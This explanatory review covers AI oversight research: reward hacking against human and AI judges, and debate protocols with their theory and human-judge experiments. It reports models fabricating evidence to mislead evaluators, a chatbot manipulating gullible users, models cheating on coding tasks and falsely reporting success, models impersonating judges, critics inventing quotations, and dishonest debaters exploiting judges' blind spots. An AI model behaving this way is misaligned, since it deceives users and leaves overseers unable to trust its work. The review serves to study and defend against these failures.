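| Passages, reward specific to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people went from slightly better than a coin toss to worse than one, so taking a majority vote among more of them would have made the result even worse. They didn't put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

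The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for one answer, while the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

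When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The time limits probably made people easier to mislead, and the reward for programs was a deliberately crude stand-in for human judgement. But the training was not designed to make the models deceive anyone.

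A low average error rate can also hide a few people who are easy to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of the users asking for therapy-like advice were gullible and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. When only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Such models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

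More capable models still produce misleading work. In developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Many such failures are still easy to catch, but the paper warns that training on reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves those they don't. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the remaining errors. But if people mistakenly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they might deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

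### A blind spot that several judges share

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI judges, which are cheaper than people and can rate millions of answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to produce the kind of answer it accepted. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A control version that learned from the correct answers showed no such inflation.

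Zhou's formula for the gap between approval and accuracy shows when this can happen. If a fraction $a$ of answers are correct, and the judge accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction $m$ of the right ones, then

$$\text{approval} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1 - a .$$

Like the rater who gives out unearned 10s, the judge does the most damage when good answers are rare. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 0.8, and Zhou observed 0.74. When the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 0.09.

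Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to models from three different developers, and in the main test all three accepted 55% of them. Training against all three judges together produced errors that a fourth judge, not used in training, also accepted. Choosing the best-rated of 16 programs had a similar effect without any training. The gap between approval and accuracy grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the programs hardly improved.

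The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, but 72% when its instructions merely told it to recompute the solution. A similar method prevented the problem altogether when used as the reward. But the judge could answer 93% of these questions correctly by itself. On the programming task, a weak judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did slightly worse with this method, so it offers little help with work that the overseer can't do.

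### Giving the judge a critic

Another approach is to train an AI to find fault with the answers. The judges in the following experiments are again AI models.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is awarded. A model was trained on difficult maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. With no critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete.

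In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones then held steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the small gain in peak accuracy less important than avoiding the collapse. Without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid it.

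But the critic exploited the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit each criticism to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. They say debate training probably produces judge hacking by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the weaker judge, though the solver then began using capital letters and accusations.

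Whether a critic helps depends partly on whether the judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. When a stronger model argued for its own answer unopposed, the weaker judge usually accepted too many wrong answers. This error does more harm in training, because it rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

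In three of the five pairs, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed how many right answers it rejected. One judge in this group, Claude Opus 4.5, initially leaned toward rejecting answers, and the critic helped mainly by persuading it to accept correct ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and adding it made no significant difference. These judges also checked far fewer claims once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as evidence instead of as a claim to verify. A single criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

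### Looking for the errors first

An honest evaluator won't replace mistakes with new ones once they are discovered, as a saboteur could. It therefore makes sense to find and correct the mistakes before a model learns to exploit them in training. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two language models to look for such mistakes in a group of five *preference models*, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

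They can't check each prediction with a person during the search, so they use disagreement among the five models as a warning sign. The search is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Given a prompt $x$, the first language model writes an answer $y$ that should leave little room for disagreement. The second sees it and writes an alternative $y'$ that should cause as much disagreement as possible. If $\pi$ and $\omega$ are their policies, the aim is

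$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x, y, y')\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the five predictions. The game also penalizes both players for moving too far from their original behaviour.

Disagreement among the preference models was a useful but imperfect sign of error. Their average prediction was right 92% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they agreed most, and 59% of the time on the tenth where they agreed least. Another language model supplied the preferences used as the correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

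Formenti and colleagues flagged a comparison if it had more disagreement than 90% of those written by the untrained language models. After training, the share of all comparisons that were both flagged and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. But the total share of wrong predictions fell from 34% to 19%, so the search mainly made errors easier to find. About half of the errors were flagged, compared with one in eight before.

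This method can't flag a mistake that all five preference models share, because they would agree on it. Zhou's results suggest that such shared mistakes are common and that training can multiply them. Formenti and colleagues haven't tested whether correcting the errors they found would make the preference models harder to exploit.

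## What does debate assume about its judge, and can it assume less?

A critic is useful to an overseer only if she can tell which of its objections are sound. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game that should make this easier. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which told her the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. The two may give the same answer, so the rules never force either to lie.

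"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than weigh up everything about both places. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

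### From a large claim to a small question

Suppose the debaters disagree about how many prime numbers there are below 100. The answer is 25, but Alice says 26. She then has to split her total, and says there are 15 primes below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first figure is correct and the second is one too high, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits that range too, and Bob again picks the part where her count is wrong. After at most seven rounds they are down to a single number, say 99, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 99 is divisible by 3 and rules against Alice.

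For the primes below a billion, the debate would take 30 rounds instead of seven. The judge could never count all those primes herself, but she would still only have to check some additions and one number.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A *polynomial-time* judge works in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. She can solve problems in P by herself, problems in NP if a single AI gives her an answer with supporting evidence to check, and any problem in PSPACE if she judges a debate of polynomially many statements. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

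Let $q$ be the question, $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ the statements, and $H$ the judge, who returns 1 if she sides with Alice. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1 .$$

The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees with her. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time $H$ for which the formula is true exactly when the correct answer is yes.

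The judge in this theorem has limited time but is honest, gives the same verdict whenever she sees the same debate, and is always correct about the final question. The adversary is whichever debater is lying, and the theorem holds whatever that debater says. Calling debate "adversarial oversight" is therefore misleading about the overseer, though it describes the debaters accurately, because the proof assumes she is completely trustworthy within her limits. The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

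Irving and colleagues don't claim that people are such judges. They worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't in order to refute it. Debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this is true.

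### One mistake is enough

Now suppose the judge knows every prime below 100 but also believes that 91 is prime. (It is 7 × 13, but it looks prime to many people.) Alice can claim 26 primes again and put the extra one at 91. Bob leads the debate to 91, as he should, and the judge sides with Alice. The judge is wrong about only one number out of 100, but the debate ends at that number. Asking her again won't help, because her error is systematic.

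This problem gets worse when there are many ways to divide up a claim. Suppose the judge is wrong about one final question in 1,000, and a dishonest debater can choose among 5,000 independent ways of splitting a false claim, each of which leaves one false statement at the end. The chance that at least one of them leads to a question the judge gets wrong is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\% .$$

The debater need not know in advance where the errors are, because training rewards whichever splits win.

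If every way of splitting the claim left two false statements instead of one, Bob could steer the debate to either one, so Alice would need the judge to be wrong about both. If the judge's errors are independent, that happens in one split in a million, and the chance that at least one of 5,000 splits works falls to 0.5%. Much of the later theory relies on the judge being harder to fool when an argument for a false claim must contain more than one false statement.

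A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows that debate can make a judge more accurate while concentrating its remaining errors on a few wrong answers. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing them and the liar had to commit to a false label first. With random pixels, its errors were spread fairly widely across the digits. In the debates, most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The rules probably contributed to this, because the debaters could reveal only pixels with some ink in them, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank area.

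A follow-up, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. With a fixed judge, as the AI grew more capable, accuracy fell under consultancy but stayed flat under debate. But debate barely did better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed to help mainly by stopping the other AI from exploiting the judge, which isn't the mechanism in the PSPACE theorem.

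### Checking one step of a long argument

Under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need exponentially many steps to work out what to say, a practical flaw unrelated to the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces this to about $T \log T$ steps for a task that takes $T$ steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

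One debate protocol models human judgement as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the work, including what she predicts a human would say wherever the work calls for human judgement. The other debater, Bob, points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the task is to draft a contract, the judge reads the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. However, Alice has to write out an argument detailed enough for a person to check at any point, and that argument could be extremely long.

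Because human judgement is "fuzzy", the main theorem lets the oracle answer at random. The same question may get a yes 80% of the time and a no otherwise, independently each time. Alice now predicts the probability of a yes at each step, and the debaters jointly flip coins to draw a yes with that probability. If Bob objects to a prediction, the judge asks people the question several times and compares their answers with the prediction.

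This deals with random error, but it requires many answers. With 10,000 answers, the judge can estimate a probability to within about one percentage point. If the task needs 50 human judgements and Alice shifts each prediction by one point in her favour, nobody will notice, but together the shifts could change the probability of the final verdict by up to 50 points. The number of answers the judge needs therefore depends on how sensitive the verdict is to small shifts.

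Systematic error, by contrast, does not count as error in the proof, because the correct answer is defined as the one the whole procedure would reach using human answers. If people consistently misread a certain kind of clause, their misreading counts as correct, and the debate will reproduce it.

How little can the judge read? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the debate and the question together, that she must inspect to reach the right verdict. For a computation that a circuit of $s$ logic gates can perform, it is at most

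$$\log_2 s + 3 .$$

Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate where she went wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and three more to check its two inputs and its output. The problems a debate can efficiently decide are provably exactly those for which the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input.

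The judge in this theorem is deterministic and makes no mistakes, and because she reads so little, she has no margin for error. If she misread each bit 1% of the time, she would misread at least one of the 23 bits in about 21% of debates, and might check the wrong gate. She could fix that by reading them twice, but rereading would not help if she misunderstood how a certain type of gate works. Alice could then lie about gates of that type.

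### Flaws that neither debater can find

If debaters split claims as they go, as in the prime-counting example, they don't have to write out the whole argument. But this allows *obfuscated arguments*, which are a problem even if the judge is perfect. For example, suppose $x$ is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that $x$ is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of $x$ into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring $x$, which is too hard for either debater. Bob has to guess, so he usually loses.

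*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate the probability that each claim is true instead of looking for the flaw. In the example, he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and all ten together no chance. Alice picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim. She is rewarded more the further off he was, and penalized if she names the wrong direction. If she can't find the flaw either, she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. After another round of the same kind, he is off by at most one percentage point. The human judge answers only in the last round, when her verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

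But Bob could say the same thing if $x$ really were prime. Alice would be telling the truth about all ten ranges, but she could still show only that he was ten points off on one of them. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both.

To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that is less sensitive to errors in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each part has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has $\rho = 10$. The claim that most studies support a drug is more stable if two thirds of them do. Overturning it would require discrediting a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are. If Bob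 denies the conclusion, his probabilities for the supportive studies have to be off by 25 percentage points on average, and Alice can expose the error.

With a stable argument, an honest Alice can win against any opponent. If the argument isn't stable, she may lose despite being right, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain on average. As before, the judge has to be right about the final questions. If Alice splits a claim into $q$ parts, Bob needs more computing power than she does, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$. That term is about a billion for ten parts, so the proof suits splits into only a few parts. The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition.

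*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If fewer than half really do, at least 17 of the 66 don't, and a random pick finds one of those 26% of the time. If she had said 50 of 99, a single wrongly counted paper could decide the matter, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol therefore doesn't let her rely on such a narrow majority.

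Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad. Over $d$ levels of splitting, he catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is one debate in 1,024, so 5,000 debates would expose a liar about 99% of the time. Checking every paper at every level would take nearly ten billion checks. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 result holds only on average.

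Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box, because any such protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions to find the flaw reliably. Doing better requires a further assumption about the judge, such as knowledge of how she arrives at her answers. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as the classical proofs would require.

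Stability also limits the damage from the judge's own mistakes. If each final answer has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong and $\rho = 4$, the conclusion after three levels is wrong at most $4^3 \times 0.1\% = 6.4\%$ of the time. After five levels the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The bound also assumes that a debater can't steer towards the questions the judge gets wrong. Stability doesn't help when the same mistake is repeated throughout the argument. If all 66 papers use the same flawed method and the judge doesn't recognize the flaw, she will approve every one of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls this a serious gap, because existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. These protocols also assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, when some of those questions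 will still divide experts.

### Letting the sceptic overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) tries to weaken the assumption about the judge. Irving explains that, in the theory of debate, a long procedure $M$ consults people at many points. Running $M$ in full would give a safe answer but is impractical, so debate is used as a shortcut to the same result. However, if people make systematic errors, even $M$ may be unsafe. Irving therefore assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which.

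His repair applies when Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes. The only restriction is that he can't mark too many:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(R(x) = 1\big) \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\mu$ is some distribution of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors in any $\varepsilon$-fraction of the answers.

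Suppose the debate is about how many primes there are below 100, and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, so Bob may overrule the judge about one number. If the judge mistakes 91 for a prime and Alice claims 26 primes, Bob corrects that answer and she loses, as she should. But she can no longer win with the true total of 25 either, because Bob can leave the mistake about 91 alone or, if the judge makes no mistakes, have 97 declared composite. Alice can still win by claiming that there are more than 20 primes, since one answer can't change that. The repair protects against errors nobody has located, but it makes exact claims impossible to defend.

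Sensitivity, $\rho$, is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues note that if a conclusion holds despite errors in any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers, its sensitivity is at most about $1/\varepsilon$. An argument that tolerates errors in 1% of the answers therefore has $\rho$ of at most about 100.

#### Which questions count?

The repair depends on which questions the distribution $\mu$ covers. These could be the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge or the questions people normally receive, but a low error rate on the questions people normally receive may not carry over to the debaters' questions.

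Measuring $\varepsilon$ on ordinary questions also creates a problem for rare subjects. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, and one ordinary question in 10,000 concerns some obscure branch of cryptography. Bob can then mark every question on the subject using only a tenth of his allowance, so Alice can't win any argument that depends on human judgement about that subject.

The researcher Wei Dai raised an extreme version of this in a comment on the post. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any program will eventually stop, and having the debaters argue about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule the oracle on all of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her case without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob chooses $R$ after seeing the question, and Bob does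 in the version of the protocol that Irving describes in most detail.

Dai also asked how to measure $\varepsilon$ without known correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that answers from better-resourced teams of experts can give some idea of $\varepsilon$ if one also knows $\mu$. He also suggested that developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this "isn't amazing". This second method shows how much protection is possible while the system still makes progress, but not how often people are wrong.

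#### A snapshot called Cliff

Bob has to fix $R$ before the debate. Otherwise, he could wait to see which question reaches the judge and mark that one. But a list covering every possible question would be far too long to write down.

Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start, after Bob has seen the question under debate. To find out whether a question is marked, one asks Cliff and then resets him to his saved state, so that he can't adapt to the course of the debate. Alice and Bob both know how Cliff would respond. Before the debate starts, the developers draw questions from $\mu$ and check that Cliff doesn't mark too many. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, he should mark about ten out of 10,000 at most. This check takes no human time, because it only involves asking Cliff what he would reject.

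But Cliff may need to have thought through an enormous number of questions in advance. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually during the debate, but doesn't know how to divide Bob's allowance between branches of an argument, because different branches can involve overlapping questions. The outcome is also unclear when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then mark only sets of questions that have a short description, so he might miss errors scattered without any pattern.

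### What a jury adds

Irving and colleagues' first suggestion in 2018 for dealing with biased judges was a majority vote among several people chosen at random. A larger jury outvotes independent random errors. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei call this result the Condorcet Jury Theorem in *Who Reviews The Reviewers*. If the organizers know how accurate each judge is, they can do better by weighting the votes. The best weight for a judge who is right with probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With these weights, one judge who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

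A jury is worth using in debate only if it helps with systematic error, because random error isn't the main problem. It can help if people have different blind spots. Suppose each judge is wrong about her own 0.1% of final questions, independently of the others. A majority of three is then wrong about only three questions in a million. The dishonest debater with 5,000 ways to split a claim now has a 1.5% chance of finding an error, down from 99% with a single judge.

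But if a tenth of each judge's errors are common to all the judges, like a misconception they all learned at school, the debater's chance is about 40%, and adding more judges would never bring it below 39%.

Drawing the judges at random also makes their errors random from the debaters' point of view. If 30% of a large pool believe that 91 is prime, each of them is wrong about it every time, but the debaters don't know who will be on the jury, and a large enough jury will almost always get the answer right. If 60% of the pool believe it, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. A jury therefore replaces the assumption that the judge is right about every final question with the considerably weaker assumption that *most of the pool* is right about each one. A dishonest debater can still search for questions on which most of the pool is wrong.

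*RoPoLL* (2026) studies juries of AI models in which some members may give arbitrarily bad scores. It shows that, without further assumptions, any method of combining the scores can tolerate corruption of at most just under half of the jury. A corrupted majority can imitate the scores an honest jury would produce for a different answer. The analysis also assumes that the judges' scores are independent given the true answer, which is hard to defend for models with similar training.

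### The judge in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The case rests on four claims:

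- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing well means giving correct answers, except for a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time.
- The error rate stays that low in use, because training continues throughout.
- A system with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm in this setting.

The fourth claim makes an imperfect judge acceptable. UK AISI assumes that every error is as harmful as it could be, as if the agent were scheming, and asks how many errors a serious act of sabotage would take. Suppose sabotage would take ten bad actions, and the agent performs 1,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 0.1%. The agent would then make about one error per run, well below ten. The argument fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across runs, or if a single bad action could cause a disaster.

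The second claim involves the judge. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, so it concentrates on systematic ones. Human answers would be too slow and expensive for most of training, so an AI model imitates the judges. The developers must show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the imitation adds few more. They must also rule out that the model deliberately misrepresents human judgement.

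Debate can reach a wrong conclusion even if the judge answers every final question correctly. A dishonest debater could use "secure" to mean "passed all its tests" in one part of an argument and "impossible to break into" in another. A judge who sees only one part at a time could correctly approve both, although together they prove nothing. Some protocols punish debaters for such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

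UK AISI considers the case weak with current techniques, and expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. It restricts the agent to technical questions, where it expects less bias than on questions about values. It also suggests letting debaters block kinds of claims that people often misjudge. Kenton and colleagues gave the judge a similar rule in their maths experiments, telling it to count a solution as wrong if it cited an advanced result without proving it, partly because the debater might have invented the result.

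UK AISI proposes estimating the remaining errors by running trial debates with human judges. In mathematics, developers could compare the verdicts with known answers, though accuracy there might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Developers would also have to decide what error rate is low enough, and UK AISI doesn't yet have a way to set that level.

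## How well do people judge debates between AI systems?

In experiments so far, people have judged debates correctly 52% to 88% of the time. In most of these experiments, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question whose answer the researchers know, and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and they make the adviser defend the wrong answer about half the time so that the judge can't succeed just by trusting it.

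Accuracy seems to depend mainly on whether the debaters can show the judge decisive evidence that she didn't already have.

### Debates about a hidden story

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked in 2019 for ways non-experts could get correct answers from experts. The first results with debate were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a story. Later, more successful experiments used longer debates and gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see.

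In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. The software marked these quotations as genuine, so debaters could lie about a passage's meaning but not its wording. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although an average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

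Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 46% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. Better debaters and more patient judges might prevent many of these errors.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges at the time. In consultancy, where it was the only adviser, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

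A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported more success with AI debaters on similar questions. People were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. They were also right more often when they were confident. In debates where the judge could not ask questions, 65% of verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. However, Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions best, so untrained people might do worse.

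Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest side.

These results fit an overseer who makes mistakes but judges more accurately when the arguments are better. Khan and colleagues warn that the results apply only where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

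### Debates about facts in the real world

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on judges who already had opinions about the topic. The 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI debaters, who had relevant reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

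In consultancy, the single adviser strongly influenced judges, who ended up right 84% of the time when it defended the truth and 37% of the time when it did not. Among mainstream judges who started with the right answer, only 40% kept it after an adviser argued against it. Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups, but its advantage over consultancy was statistically significant only for the mainstream group.

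In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no private sources. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research into them. After reading three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again.

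In the main debate experiment, with 92 participants, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 21% of participants changed from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after), as 20% changed from wrong to right and 23% from right to wrong. The consultancy participants' average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

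The gain from debate looks large partly because that group happened to start below 50%, and its final accuracy was still not much better than chance. People's earlier beliefs also still affected their accuracy after the debate. Those who began with the correct general belief finished at 70%, while those who began with the false one rose from 20% to 44%.

| Study | What the debaters had that the judge lacked | Judge alone | One adviser | Debate |
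|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | A story, with verified quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | A story, with verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Only their general knowledge | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues think debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, rather than when it has to change a belief they already hold. They cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which AI judges did little better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had no private information. The table fits this explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The judges in the first two studies were trained or experienced and saw many debates, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants each saw one. Nobody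 has yet tested human judges while varying only how much the debaters know that the judges don't.

### Do several judges do better than one?

Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate in different experiments and sorted them into 72 groups of three. The members never met, and the researchers counted their votes from before and after the debate. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. The researchers also weighted each vote by the judge's confidence after the debate, so that one very confident judge could outvote two hesitant ones. With this weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and the groups reached two more correct verdicts out of 72 after the debate than they did under majority voting.

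Random errors would produce roughly this result. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of participants were right after the debate. If judges with that accuracy erred independently, a majority vote of three would be right about 63% of the time.

But the average combines groups with very different accuracy. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, but only 44% of the time where most had started with the false one. Juries rely on the assumption that most of the pool is right about each question, and this failed for an identifiable set of people who shared a misconception.

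In another experiment, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. When one person discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, the person's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be due to chance.

### Tricks that move a verdict

None of these experiments tried deliberately to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did so with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick:

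- keeping the argument anchored to the facts that side had presented first;
- reasoning with a logical fallacy, such as pretending there are only two possibilities;
- using unnecessary legal or technical jargon;
- making the same case at greater length.

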